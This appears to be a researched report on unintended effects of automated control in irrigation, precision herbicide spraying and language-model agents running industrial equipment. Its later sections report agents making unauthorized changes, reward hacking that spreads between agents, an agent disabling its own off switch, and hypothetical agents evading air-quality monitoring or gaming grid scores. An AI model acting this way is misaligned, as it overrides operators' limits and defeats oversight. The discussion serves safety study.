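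More efficient irrigation makes thirsty crops cheaper to grow, which gives farmers a reason to plant them. Hendricks and Peterson, who studied more than 14,000 Kansas fields over 16 years, note that irrigators there pay for the energy to pump groundwater but not for the water. If pumping costs 4 cents per cubic meter, each cubic meter that the crop uses costs 6 cents with the old sprinklers in the table and 4.8 cents with the new equipment. The lower cost produces a rebound effect like the one at coal plants. Precise equipment can also run on weak wells, so farmers can keep using a well for longer as the water level falls.

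The increase in pumping was measured on working farms, so it may have other explanations, such as farmers buying the nozzles because they already planned to irrigate more. But the finding fits the farmers' incentives and is hard to reconcile with the idea that efficient equipment saves groundwater by itself.

Both papers show how saving water on a farm can fail to help the basin. They study efficient equipment and don't test a learned controller, so they don't show an effect of AI.

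### What a learned irrigation schedule might change

A learned irrigation controller could use soil-moisture readings and weather forecasts to decide when to water and how much. If the owner wants it to maximize profit, its problem is roughly

$$\max_{w}\;\;p\,Y(w)-c\sum_t w_t ,$$

where $w_t$ is the water applied on day $t$, $Y(w)$ is the harvest, $p$ is the price of the crop and $c$ is the cost of pumping a unit of water. The objective doesn't include the water that returns to the aquifer.

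Good timing can reduce waste, but it can also help a crop take up more water. Suppose the farmer in the second column of the table adds such a controller and still pumps 240,000 cubic meters. The crop now uses 215,000 instead of 200,000, evaporation stays at 16,000, and only 9,000 seeps back. The harvest grows and the metered pumping stays the same, but the basin loses 231,000 cubic meters, slightly more than with the old sprinklers.

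In a trial that compared only pumping and harvests on two plots, the irrigation controller would look successful because the farm gets more crop from the same water. The trial would miss any effect on water supplies elsewhere in the basin. To find that effect, researchers would need to estimate evaporation from the field and track water levels in nearby wells and rivers. One field is usually too small to change those levels noticeably, so the controller would have to run on many farms in one basin, preferably with a similar basin for comparison.

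None of the irrigation studies described here measured how a learned controller affects the water in a whole basin. The risk that learned scheduling will drain aquifers faster is therefore inferred from how irrigation affects water supplies. Any promise that it will leave more water in rivers is also an inference, because a lower meter reading on a farm doesn't show that more water stays in the river.

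### Caps on extraction

Grafton and colleagues recommend capping the total amount of water that irrigators may extract and measuring water across the whole basin. They also want governments to assess uncertainties, weigh trade-offs and understand irrigators' incentives before promoting efficient equipment.

With a cap, farmers can still use their savings to grow more, but only within the limit. A cap on pumping may need to fall when equipment improves, however. In the last column of the table, the farmer keeps to a limit of 300,000 cubic meters, and the basin still loses more than before. To hold that loss at the original 230,000, regulators would have to lower the limit to

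$$300{,}000\times\frac{230}{270}\approx 256{,}000\ \text{cubic meters}.$$

Regulators could instead limit the water that a farm removes from the basin. Chicago Policy Review distinguishes a right to apply a certain amount of water from a right to deplete an aquifer by a certain amount. A right to deplete matches the environmental goal better, but a meter on the pump can't measure depletion.

There is some evidence from Kansas that caps can work. Irrigators in one scheme there agreed to reduce their water use, and in its fourth year they were staying within the lower levels and still getting reasonable yields. But this is only one scheme, and good rainfall can make a limit easier to meet. Farmers elsewhere may not accept such limits, and Chicago Policy Review describes water taxes and extraction quotas as unpopular.

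A pumping cap would be easy to build into a learned controller. If a farm may pump $K$ cubic meters in a season, the controller has to satisfy $\sum_t w_t\le K$. It can always do so, because the constraint limits only its own commands. Someone outside the farm still has to set $K$, because the controller has no information about how much the neighbors pump.

### How a camera-guided sprayer works

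Farmers usually apply herbicide by broadcast spraying, which covers the whole field, even where there are no weeds. See & Spray, which the American machinery maker John Deere launched in 2021, sprays only where it detects weeds. According to John Deere's *See & Spray™ Customers See 59% Average Herbicide Savings in 2024* (2024), cameras on the boom, the long arm that carries the nozzles, scan the ground as the machine moves. Onboard processors classify each plant as crop or weed and open individual nozzles over the weeds.

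Weed spraying is under closed-loop control when image-recognition software finds the weeds and a threshold determines whether a nozzle opens. The cameras scan more than 2,500 square feet a second at speeds of up to 15 miles an hour, or an acre about every 17 seconds, so nobody could approve each decision. A person can only choose the settings beforehand and check the field afterwards.

The first version of Deere's sprayer detected green plants on bare soil, which is easier than telling a weed from a crop. Later versions detected weeds among corn, soybeans and cotton. AgriNews' *Deere highlights updated sprayer technology* (2026) reports that the second generation, for the 2027 model year, has sharper cameras and more processing power, and can also be used in wheat, barley, canola, sugar beets and edible beans.

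Operators can adjust two settings that affect how much the machine sprays. The sensitivity setting determines the confidence level at which the software classifies a plant as a weed. The buffer, which can be small, medium or large, changes how many nozzles open and for how long.

### Choosing the threshold

A higher sensitivity setting catches more weeds but also sprays more spots where there are none. Suppose the software gives a plant a probability $q$ of being a weed. Let $h$ be the cost of spraying that spot and $L$ the loss if a weed survives there. Spraying is worthwhile if

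$$qL>h,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q>\frac{h}{L}.$$

If spraying costs 0.2 cents and a surviving weed reduces this year's harvest by 1 cent, the nozzle should open when the probability of a weed is above 20%. But if the weed's seeds will cost another 9 cents in later years, the total loss $L$ is 10 cents and the nozzle should open above 2%. A farmer who counts only this season's costs will therefore choose a sensitivity that is too low.

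The savings also shrink as the number of weeds grows. If weeds are scattered at random, with $d$ weeds per square meter, and each one causes the machine to spray an area $a$, the share of the field that stays unsprayed is $e^{-da}$. If $a$ is half a square meter, one weed per 10 square meters leaves 95% of the field unsprayed, one per square meter leaves 61%, and four per square meter leave 14%. Weeds often grow in patches, which leaves more of the field unsprayed than this formula predicts.

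### Acreage and savings, 2024 to 2026

John Deere reports that customers used See & Spray on five times as much land in 2025 as in 2024. Deere & Co.'s *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (August 2026) included a less precise update.

| Season | Land sprayed | Average herbicide saving | Spray mix saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | More than 1 million acres | 59% | About 8 million gallons |
| 2025 | More than 5 million acres | Nearly 50% | Nearly 31 million gallons |
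| 2026 | "Significantly more" than in 2025 | More than 50% | Not stated |

About a third of the North American sprayers ordered for the 2027 model year included See & Spray, so its use will probably keep growing.

The manufacturer calculated the savings by comparing targeted spraying with an assumed broadcast application over the same land. For 2024, John Deere estimated the volume by assuming 15 gallons of mix per acre. Most of that mix is water, so the volume of herbicide is much smaller. The percentage may have been lower in 2025 because of the heavy weed pressure and frequent rain that John Deere (2025) describes, or because the customer base changed.

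The 2025 percentage covers only non-residual herbicides, which kill weeds that have already sprouted. Residual herbicides stay active in the soil and kill weeds as they emerge, and many farmers spray them over the whole field. If residual products made up half of a farm's herbicide use, a 50% saving on non-residual products would cut the total by 25%. The figures also would not show a rebound effect. Targeted spraying makes each pass cheaper, so a farmer might spray more often. If each pass used half as much herbicide, a second pass would cancel the saving. It is unclear whether farmers do this.

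John Deere's pricing could also affect how people use the technology. In 2025 it introduced a fee for each acre left unsprayed, at $5 in a growing crop and $1 on fallow land. On 1,000 acres of crops, the company would earn $2,500 if half the land went unsprayed and $3,500 if 70% did. It therefore earns more in the short run when customers choose a lower sensitivity. But customers control the setting, and the company would risk losing them if their fields filled with weeds. For 2026 it also offered an unlimited annual license, with a fee that doesn't depend on how much land goes unsprayed.

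### Weed control in field trials

Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing herbicide application methods with See & Spray™ technology in soybean*, found that targeted spraying at a medium detection setting cut herbicide use after the crop emerged by 28.4 to 62.4%. Weed control was at most 1% worse than with broadcast spraying and stayed at 93% or higher for every weed tested, including Palmer amaranth, a fast-growing pigweed that is a serious problem for American soybean growers.

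The trial supports John Deere's claim that farmers can save a lot of herbicide without losing control of weeds that season. It gives less support to the company's claims about yield. In trials that John Deere sponsored and universities and other outside researchers ran in seven states, soybean yields rose by an average of 2 bushels an acre and by as much as 4.8. Spraying less herbicide on the crop could raise yields by damaging the plants less. Avent and colleagues found slightly less damage, by up to 5 percentage points, but this didn't increase the yield.

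Savings vary from farm to farm. John Deere's 2024 announcement cites an Iowa State University study in which See & Spray saved an average of 76% of the product and $15.70 an acre. In data from 75 Pennsylvania fields, published by the Soybean Research & Information Network, larger fields tended to need a smaller share of their area sprayed. John Wallace, who worked on those trials, says the results also depend on how well earlier herbicides worked, when the farmer sprays and which sensitivity setting the operator chooses. The Pennsylvania trials used the lowest setting, which Wallace acknowledges meant accepting some risk of missed weeds to use less herbicide.

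Short trials can miss what happens to weeds that survive spraying. Science Societies' *Targeted weed management with precision sprayers in corn and soybean* describes trials in which researchers judged weed control 21 days after spraying. That is long enough to see whether the herbicide worked, but too early to count the seeds those weeds will leave in the soil.

### Seeds from the weeds that survive

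Researchers in Arkansas tracked the seed bank, the store of living seeds in the soil, for three years in soybeans, comparing broadcast spraying with See & Spray at its highest and lowest sensitivity. Every plot received a broadcast residual herbicide before the crop emerged and two more applications afterwards.

The seed banks were similar at the start. They didn't grow under broadcast spraying or at the highest sensitivity. At the lowest sensitivity, the number of weeds increased every year:

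| Year | Weeds per hectare at lowest sensitivity | Share of field sprayed if each weed needs half a square meter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 867 | 4% |
| 2 | 2,870 | 13% |
| 3 | 11,300 | 43% |

The last column is only an illustration, calculated by applying the earlier formula to these counts. It shows how missed weeds can cancel the savings from a low setting by producing more weeds to spray in later years. The Arkansas Agricultural Experiment Station's *Precision Agriculture Research Measures Effectiveness of See & Spray Technology* reports that the Palmer amaranth population grew by 280%, or nearly quadrupled, each year.

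Jason Norsworthy, who worked on both this trial and the 2024 comparison, explains that a lower setting sprays only larger weeds. The pigweeds missed earlier had become too hard to control by the next application, and they produced seed. According to the University of Arkansas Cooperative Extension Service, the machine missed morning glories least often, followed by grasses, Palmer amaranth and yellow nutsedge. A low setting could therefore gradually change which weeds dominate a field, although that is an inference from the detection rates.

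The low setting also came with a slightly higher yield, by about 4 bushels of soybeans an acre. A farmer who looked only at the herbicide bill and the harvest would see both improve while the seed bank grew. For that farmer, the seed bank growth that researchers measured in a trial would be a side effect, not a trade-off like the one Wallace describes.

The highest setting prevented the problem in the same trial, so the remedy is fairly simple. Farmers who rent their land year to year may have less reason to use that setting, since the next tenant would inherit the weed seeds. A landlord could require a minimum sensitivity or check the field before harvest. According to AgriNews, the second generation of See & Spray can also map weeds whether it sprays selected spots or the whole field. A farmer could compare the maps from year to year to see whether weeds are spreading. But the maps come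 from the same cameras that miss small weeds, so someone should also walk part of the field.

### Herbicide resistance

Missed weeds could speed up or slow the evolution of herbicide resistance. More weeds produce more seeds, and each seed is another chance for a rare resistant mutation. The Arkansas field had 13 times as many weeds in the third year as in the first, so this risk would grow roughly 13-fold if each plant produced the same number of seeds. Plants at the edge of a sprayed patch may also receive a weak dose. If that dose kills only the most sensitive plants, the survivors' offspring will tend to be harder to kill.

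Resistance gives a weed no advantage where no herbicide is sprayed. If ordinary weeds survive in unsprayed spots, they can breed with resistant ones and keep resistance less common. Farmers use a similar method when they plant some ordinary crops near insect-resistant ones as a refuge for insects that are still vulnerable.

Camera-guided spraying could also favor weeds that are hard to recognize. If plants that stay small or resemble the crop escape more often, their traits will become more common. Centuries of hand weeding in rice fields similarly favored barnyard grasses that look like young rice. Residual herbicides and occasional broadcast spraying would weaken this effect, because neither depends on a camera recognizing the weed.

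The Arkansas trial counted weeds and seeds, which doesn't show whether the surviving weeds were resistant. All of these effects are therefore inferred from mechanism. Researchers could test for them by collecting seeds from the different plots and spraying all the seedlings with the same dose.

### The benefits of spraying less

Herbicides can harm plants outside the field when they drift, and rain can wash them into streams. If a farmer sprays half as much of the same product, less can drift or run off. Avent and colleagues' results suggest that farmers can spray much less with little loss of weed control, so they can reduce the environmental harm without letting more weed seeds build up in the soil.

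The size of that benefit is uncertain, because the trials described above measured herbicide use, weeds and crops but not water quality or wildlife. Cutting herbicide use in the middle of a dry field may do less good than cutting it by the same amount beside a stream just before a storm. The benefit could shrink if weeds got out of control, because the farmer might return to broadcast spraying or plow more often, which exposes soil to erosion.

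The newer machines can also estimate how much living plant material is in each part of a field and adjust the rate of fungicides, nutrients or the chemicals that prepare a crop for harvest. Zach Becker, John Deere's product manager for See & Spray, told AgriNews that a farmer could give more product to the thickest growth or instead give more nutrients to plants that have fallen behind.

Which rule works better depends on why the plants are small. If they lack nitrogen, extra fertilizer can help them catch up. If a lack of water has stunted them, they may not be able to use the extra fertilizer, and the next heavy rain could carry it into groundwater. These outcomes are an inference from how plants use fertilizer. The camera detects small plants in both cases but doesn't directly measure the cause, so a farmer could reduce the risk by testing the soil before choosing the rule.

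### Yield and ecosystems

*Responsible artificial intelligence in agriculture requires systemic understanding of risks and externalities* (Asaf Tzachor and colleagues, 2022) reviews possible risks of AI in farming more broadly, but doesn't measure the effects of a particular system. Earlier farm technologies that raised yields also contributed to pollution, new combinations of pests and a loss of biodiversity. Tzachor and colleagues argue that learned systems could repeat this if their designers put yield ahead of the health of ecosystems. They recommend involving applied ecologists in the design process and trying new systems first in closely monitored test environments.

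Irrigation partly fits this warning. Farmers in Kansas had good reasons to grow more crops or crops that needed more water, and the aquifer didn't affect their costs until pumping became more expensive. But they made these changes in response to better nozzles, with no learned controller involved. Under the same incentives, a program that maximized profit might make such changes more consistently, which is a reason to set caps before these programs become common.

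The spraying results show that the problem isn't limited to systems that maximize yield. See & Spray is mainly meant to reduce herbicide use, which most ecologists would welcome, but at its lowest sensitivity setting it still let weed seeds build up in the soil. An objective that counted only herbicide would have this fault even if environmental regulators wrote it. Counting surviving weeds as well would help, as would setting a minimum sensitivity.

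Tzachor and colleagues also warn that if many farms used the same algorithms to water and fertilize large areas of one crop, a single model error or badly calibrated sensors could lead to too much fertilizer, damaged soil life and widespread crop failures. In Australia, one supplier's faulty update likewise affected the forecasts for 34 power plants. John Deere's See & Spray covered more than 5 million acres in 2025, and the company delivers new features through software updates. An update that made the cameras miss more weeds could affect many farms in the same week. Farmers would probably notice the surviving weeds and could spray again, but only if they checked while the weeds were still small enough to kill.

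## Language-model agents in plants, grids and farms

The controllers in the earlier sections choose among actions that engineers listed in advance. The learned controller at the Trane plants set twelve commands every five minutes, and a camera-guided sprayer opens a nozzle or leaves it shut. A language-model agent can take steps that nobody at the site thought of beforehand. It is a program built around a model such as GPT or Claude, which reads and writes text and uses software tools to carry out a task. If a building manager asks an agent to cut the cooling bill, it might read the chillers' manuals, write a script that changes the setpoints overnight and edit the threshold of an alarm that keeps interrupting the script.

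### From setpoints to tools

A rule such as "no chiller setpoint above 42°F" works because the action is a number that another program can check. An agent that can write code could obey this rule and still send out water warmer than 42°F, for example by changing a sensor's calibration. It can also set intermediate goals, so it might first get access to the ventilation system to use less chiller power. Its actions could then affect humidity and air quality, which the people who wrote the chiller's limits had no reason to cover.

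Engineers can remove most of this freedom. If the agent's only tool is a function that accepts a setpoint between 40 and 42°F, its side effects will be much like those of the earlier controllers. Unlike those controllers, though, the agent can respond to the same readings differently on different days, because developers usually build some randomness into a language model's output.

### The LC-Opt cooling benchmark

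In *LC-Opt*, Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and the computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise, built a test environment from a detailed simulation of the cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at the laboratory. Liquid carries heat from the servers to a hot-water loop, and cooling towers release it outdoors. One group of programs adjusts the temperature of the water returning from the towers, and its reward is the negative of the towers' power use. Another group controls the coolant's temperature and flow, as well as the valves that divide it among groups of servers, and is rewarded for keeping the servers cool.

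The main comparison used two towers and five server cabinets. The rules follow an industry guideline for building controls. The target range for the servers was 20 to 40°C.

| Controllers | Time in target range | Average tower power (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for towers and servers | 76.9% | 237.3 |
| Learned for towers, rules for servers | 79.2% | 246.5 |
| Rules for towers, learned for servers without valve control | 64.9% | 217.6 |
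| Learned for both, best design | 95.6% | 206.5 |

In the second row, tower power went up even though the tower controller's only goal was to reduce it. Naug and colleagues attribute this to the server rules, which moved the valves aggressively. A controller can therefore do worse on its own objective because of how a neighboring controller behaves, and testing either one alone would miss this.

The best design also worked in larger simulated systems that it had not trained on, though with 15 cabinets it used 2% more tower power than the rules. With 25 cabinets, the rules kept servers in range 83.1% of the time, better than with five cabinets, and the learned controllers did so 92.6% of the time. These figures from the paper contradict Naug and colleagues' conference slides, which say that the rules' performance "collapses" at 25 cabinets.

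The team then trained small language models to copy the learned controllers' decisions. A version of Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, achieved lower average server temperatures and lower cooling-tower power use than the controllers it had copied. This model only filled in setpoints and valve positions, so the result is weak evidence about agents that can write code or choose their own tools. The proposed full system would add a separate agent to manage control parameters.

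The language model can also explain its actions, which the team hopes will make operators trust it. In one example it justified a warmer coolant setpoint partly by "cascading social benefits" in regions short of energy, though nothing in the reward refers to social benefits. A human expert also found that the explanation didn't say why the coolant was divided among the servers as it was. The model produces these descriptions alongside its actions, so they can't replace a log of inputs and thresholds like the one Australia's regulator suggests for bidding programs.

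The tower reward counts power but not water, although the simulation includes evaporation from the towers. A language model that learns to copy the tower controller will copy this omission too. All of these results are simulated. The slides describe a later "shadow mode", followed by live use. In shadow mode, a controller typically runs beside a real plant without acting on it.

### Tests in buildings, grids, process plants and farming

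Evidence from real buildings is scarce. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models in heating and cooling, published between 2023 and March 2026. Four reached the pilot stage, and none reported sustained operation. The team judged three systems close to ready for industry and the other 63 suitable only for research. Companies may be using agents without publishing the results, and a review of journal papers would miss those uses.

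One of the reviewed systems, by Sawada and colleagues, controlled a real office. A model received heat maps of the room, sensor data and the occupants' comments, and issued the setpoints. In another study, a team of agents recommended different settings when researchers ran it again on the same problem. Neubauer and colleagues conclude that language models are more useful for interpreting manuals, sensor names and operators' questions than for replacing numerical controllers. Model-predictive control and reinforcement learning remain better suited to fast decisions.

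In process plants, researchers want to use agents to handle faults that the ordinary control logic doesn't cover. An operator must then read alarms, diagrams and procedures and find a way to keep the plant running safely. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) propose that the agent plan the recovery while a separate validator uses logical rules or a simulation to check each step before any equipment moves. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) also used a language model for continuous control and found that it performed similarly to PID. The model's failures included not following instructions and using rough approximations of the process equations.

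The earlier system depended on prompting the model again during a task. Repeated attempts are risky if the only test is whether a validator accepts the plan. Suppose a validator wrongly accepts 2% of bad plans. If an agent submits ten different bad plans and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is $1-0.98^{10}\approx18\%$. A plant could reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts and calling an operator when the limit is reached.

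*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) takes a similar approach to factory automation. Its agents receive reports of events, such as a part arriving at a station, and send commands in a fixed format through software that mirrors the equipment. Training the models on examples of control commands made their commands more accurate.

Grid research has also been limited to simulation. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes GridDebugAgent, which repairs a simulated network when voltages leave 95 to 105% of normal or a line carries more than its rated load. It can change generators' output, switch lines and disconnect customers, and it recalculates the power flows after each attempt. If designers scored such an agent only on clearing violations, it could get a perfect score by disconnecting more customers than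 necessary. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) combines a language model with a learned controller to switch lines in another simulator. *Grid-Mind* (2026), which introduces an agent for studying requests to connect new plants, calls the use of language-model agents in grid operations an early-stage field.

The most ambitious farming test covered a simulated growing season of 241 days. In *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, 2026), agents based on the model GPT-5.6 Luna decided when to water and fertilize wheat. One agent summarized the state of the crop, a second chose an action, and a third checked the amount. A fixed program then blocked any action outside preset limits, and a fourth agent later reviewed the outcome. The season took 964 calls to the model, or four a day.

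The language-model agents did about as well as a reinforcement-learning controller under the conditions it had trained on, which were one year's weather at a site near South Dakota. They did much better when tested with a different soil and climate, and they used far less water and fertilizer. This is promising for farms that lack training data. But a controller trained on one site and one year's weather is easy to beat elsewhere, and one trained on varied weather might have adapted better.

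The checking agent in this system could raise or lower the amount of fertilizer but couldn't cancel the application. It also ran on the same model as the agent that chose the action, so both could make the same mistake. The stated objective counts the harvest and the water and fertilizer applied. It doesn't separately count the nitrogen that washes into groundwater, though using less fertilizer would usually reduce that too.

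### General penalties for side effects

Site managers found it hard to list every limit even for twelve chiller commands. Listing everything that an agent with several tools might damage would be far harder. Researchers have therefore looked for a penalty that discourages side effects in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract it from the task reward:

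$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state. The function $d$ measures the agent's effects by how far the actual state departs from that baseline, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty.

If a side-effect penalty uses the starting state as its baseline, the agent may interfere with changes that other people want. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a conveyor belt carrying sushi to a customer. The starting state can't be restored once someone eats the sushi, so an agent can avoid a penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Another baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted, but this can lead the agent to undo its own work. An agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt may then put it back and let it break, because the vase would have broken without the agent. The stepwise baseline avoids both problems by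 comparing each action with doing nothing at that step.

For the measure $d$, they propose relative reachability, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big).$$

$\mathcal S$ is the set of all states, and $R(s;x)$ is 1 if the agent can certainly get from $s$ to $x$ and 0 if it never can. A version with discounting assigns lower values to states that take longer to reach. If a plant has ten possible states, all reachable under the baseline, and burning out a pump puts four of them permanently out of reach, the penalty is 0.4. Damaging the plant further would put more states out of reach and raise the penalty. A test of only whether the agent can restore the baseline state would already give the maximum penalty after the pump burned out, so further damage would not raise it.

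Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace states with goals. The designer supplies extra reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_n$, called auxiliary goals, which can even be random. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the total future reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent could earn on goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Write $\varnothing$ for doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

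$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)} .$$

The idea is that wrecking an expensive machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers should have specified. The absolute value also penalizes gains in ability. Otherwise, an agent could avoid being switched off without penalty, since staying on makes most goals easier to achieve.

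Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, where an agent had to avoid side effects such as pushing a crate into a corner it couldn't get it out of. As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough. However, the version that learned without a model of the world still disabled its own off switch, because the shutdown came one step later than the comparison covered. Turner and colleagues suggest simulating further ahead, and their planning agents looked nine steps ahead. At a plant where the agent acts every five minutes, nine steps cover 45 minutes, while boiler corrosion takes months to appear. In a later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects in a much larger game world.

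### A plant that can't do nothing

In those grid worlds, an agent that does nothing just stands still, but many industrial processes need constant action. For example, a reactor that produces heat may need a steady flow of cooling water. A program sets the pump each minute and is rewarded for the electricity it saves. The pump stops if it receives no command. The two auxiliary goals are to maximize output of product A and to maximize output of product B over the coming week. The table gives illustrative values and uses $\lambda=1$.

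| Action | Reward | $Q_A$ | $Q_B$ | Score if the baseline is no command | Score if the baseline is normal flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal flow | 0 | 100 | 80 | −5.0 | 0 |
| Reduced flow, which damages the catalyst | 0.2 | 70 | 50 | −2.8 | −0.13 |
| No command, which trips the reactor | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | −0.33 |

If the baseline is sending no command, which leads to a trip, normal flow gets a penalty of $(80+70)/(20+10)=5$ because it leaves the plant much better off than a trip would. Damaging the catalyst gets a smaller penalty because its result is closer to that of a trip. Tripping the reactor has no penalty and saves the most electricity, so the program would choose it. If the baseline is normal flow, the order of the penalties reverses and the program keeps the reactor cool.

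"Doing nothing" could instead mean leaving the pump at its last setting. This baseline is reasonable for a few minutes but gets worse as conditions change. Operators of the butadiene column in Yokkaichi had to adjust its valves about every 15 minutes, so simulating an hour without adjustments would describe a badly run column.

A better baseline for a plant is what its fallback controller would do, which the mathematics allows. In a later method that rewards an agent for keeping future tasks possible, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues use a baseline policy that represents a default course of action. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes attainable utility preservation with a designated baseline action, which need not be inaction. But a fallback baseline treats the old controller's side effects as normal. If the plant already evaporates too much water under the old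 rules, the agent receives no penalty for continuing, and it may receive one for an improvement that changes what the plant can do.

The penalty can also miss effects outside the plant's data. If the state contains only temperatures, flows and power, draining a neighbor's well changes none of the $Q_i$. Someone has to think of the well to add it to the state. Random auxiliary goals help only with effects the agent's model of the world includes.

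### How often current agents exceed their instructions

These penalties assume an agent that can calculate $Q_i$, which language models don't normally do. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by testing finished agents. Some systems add a separate guard that gives each tool only the permissions it needs or blocks actions that are hard to reverse. A guard for equipment would need to account for some physics, because an agent can restore a setpoint in a second without recovering the water that evaporated in the meantime.

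*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often agents do more than users ask. It gave 11 models the same 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In a typical task, the user asks the agent to reply to a customer about an outage, and the agent should leave a linked internal ticket alone. A program that used no language model compared every change an agent made with a list of permitted changes and counted any change not on the list as a violation.

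Agents made an unauthorized change in 15.2% of the runs. Even among the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% contained one. Ambiguous requests account for much of this, because the benchmark counts any action before a clarifying question as a violation and has no other goal for these tasks. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change. The rate also varied with how closely the records were linked:

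| Situation | Runs with an unauthorized change |
|---|---|
| Isolated record | 9.4% |
| Record that people outside the organization can receive | 11.0% |
| Records in a series or thread | 22.1% |
| Related records in several tools | 21.0% |

An agent with access to a building's controls, maintenance tickets and energy contracts would be in the last situation. But each benchmark task contained a deliberate trap, so these rates aren't forecasts for ordinary work. The rates also ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, and newer versions of the models may do better.

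The permitted list blocks any action that isn't on it, whereas the limits at the chiller plants allowed anything nobody had forbidden. Forgetting to list a useful action therefore blocks it, and someone is likely to notice. That makes the list a good design for an agent's commands, but it doesn't cover their physical consequences, since an authorized setpoint can still raise water use or wear out a fan.

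Coding agents can also do damage while completing an innocent task, for example by deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of such agents, calls this "harmful success." At a plant, an agent asked to repair a data connection might leave the control network open to outsiders, and the job would look finished because the connection worked again.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

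*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, that cheating by one agent led others to cheat. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. They could submit correct code that failed this test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code just to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. When agents could read a shared record in which a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The instructions and models were the same. Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated too.

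Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbors and nothing was marked as accepted. One agent in each network was designed to cheat. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced the share of agents cheating after three rounds from 30% to 12%. When the networks moved on to a second problem, every agent followed the rule.

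These experiments matter for physical control because safety calculations often assume that failures are independent. Suppose ten agents manage ten buildings and one of them cheats. If the other nine each had a separate 7% chance of cheating, the chance that all nine would cheat is about 4 in 100 billion. If all nine see the first agent's cheating accepted and each then has a 94% chance of cheating, the chance that all nine cheat is $0.94^9\approx57\%$. Herding among car chargers needs a shared price or clock, and the Australian forecasting failure needed a shared supplier, but a shared record of past work is enough to make these agents fail together.

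It is unclear how far this applies to agents that control equipment. Vaid used only programming problems and planted the first cheat in most experiments. No honest solution could pass the faulty test, which made cheating unusually tempting. An agent running a building would face similar pressure if its manager demanded a 20% energy saving that no legitimate change could achieve. It might meet the target by shutting off ventilation whenever nobody was measuring air quality. Agents at separate sites would copy this only if they could read each other's logs or instructions. Agents that can enter only setpoints within narrow limits also have fewer ways to cheat.

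The choice of model matters too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5 did, so one good result doesn't show that a model will resist in other settings. A reviewer that blocks commands before they reach a valve would also prevent most of the harm, even if agents kept trying, and in Vaid's experiment it would have stopped 171 of 172 attempts.

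Controlled experiments on software measured the spread of cheating, and its spread among agents that run equipment is inferred from those results. Such cheating would also be a gamed reward rather than a side effect. Agents that copy each other's cheats might equally copy an honest energy-saving trick that has a harmful side effect, but Vaid didn't test that.

### Guidance for operators and grids

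CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the most specific official advice. It says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, meaning the computers that run physical equipment, because the models can produce plausible but false information. CISA, the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, wrote the guidance with Australia's cyber security center, other US agencies and partners in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

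The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, since trouble can escalate before anyone notices. They also recommend that operators:

- set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to staff;
- record the AI's actions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines;
- send data out of the control network for the AI to use, so that the AI doesn't need permanent access to the network;
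- keep staff practiced in running the plant without AI.

In their guidance, CISA and its partners place language models mainly in business networks, where the models may analyze exported data, and place predictive models closer to the machines. Running critical infrastructure with a system that acts without human approval, like the one in the simulated wheat field, would go against this advice. But the guidance is voluntary. CISA and its partners also ask each owner to examine its own site, and they say little about what happens when many sites use the same agent.

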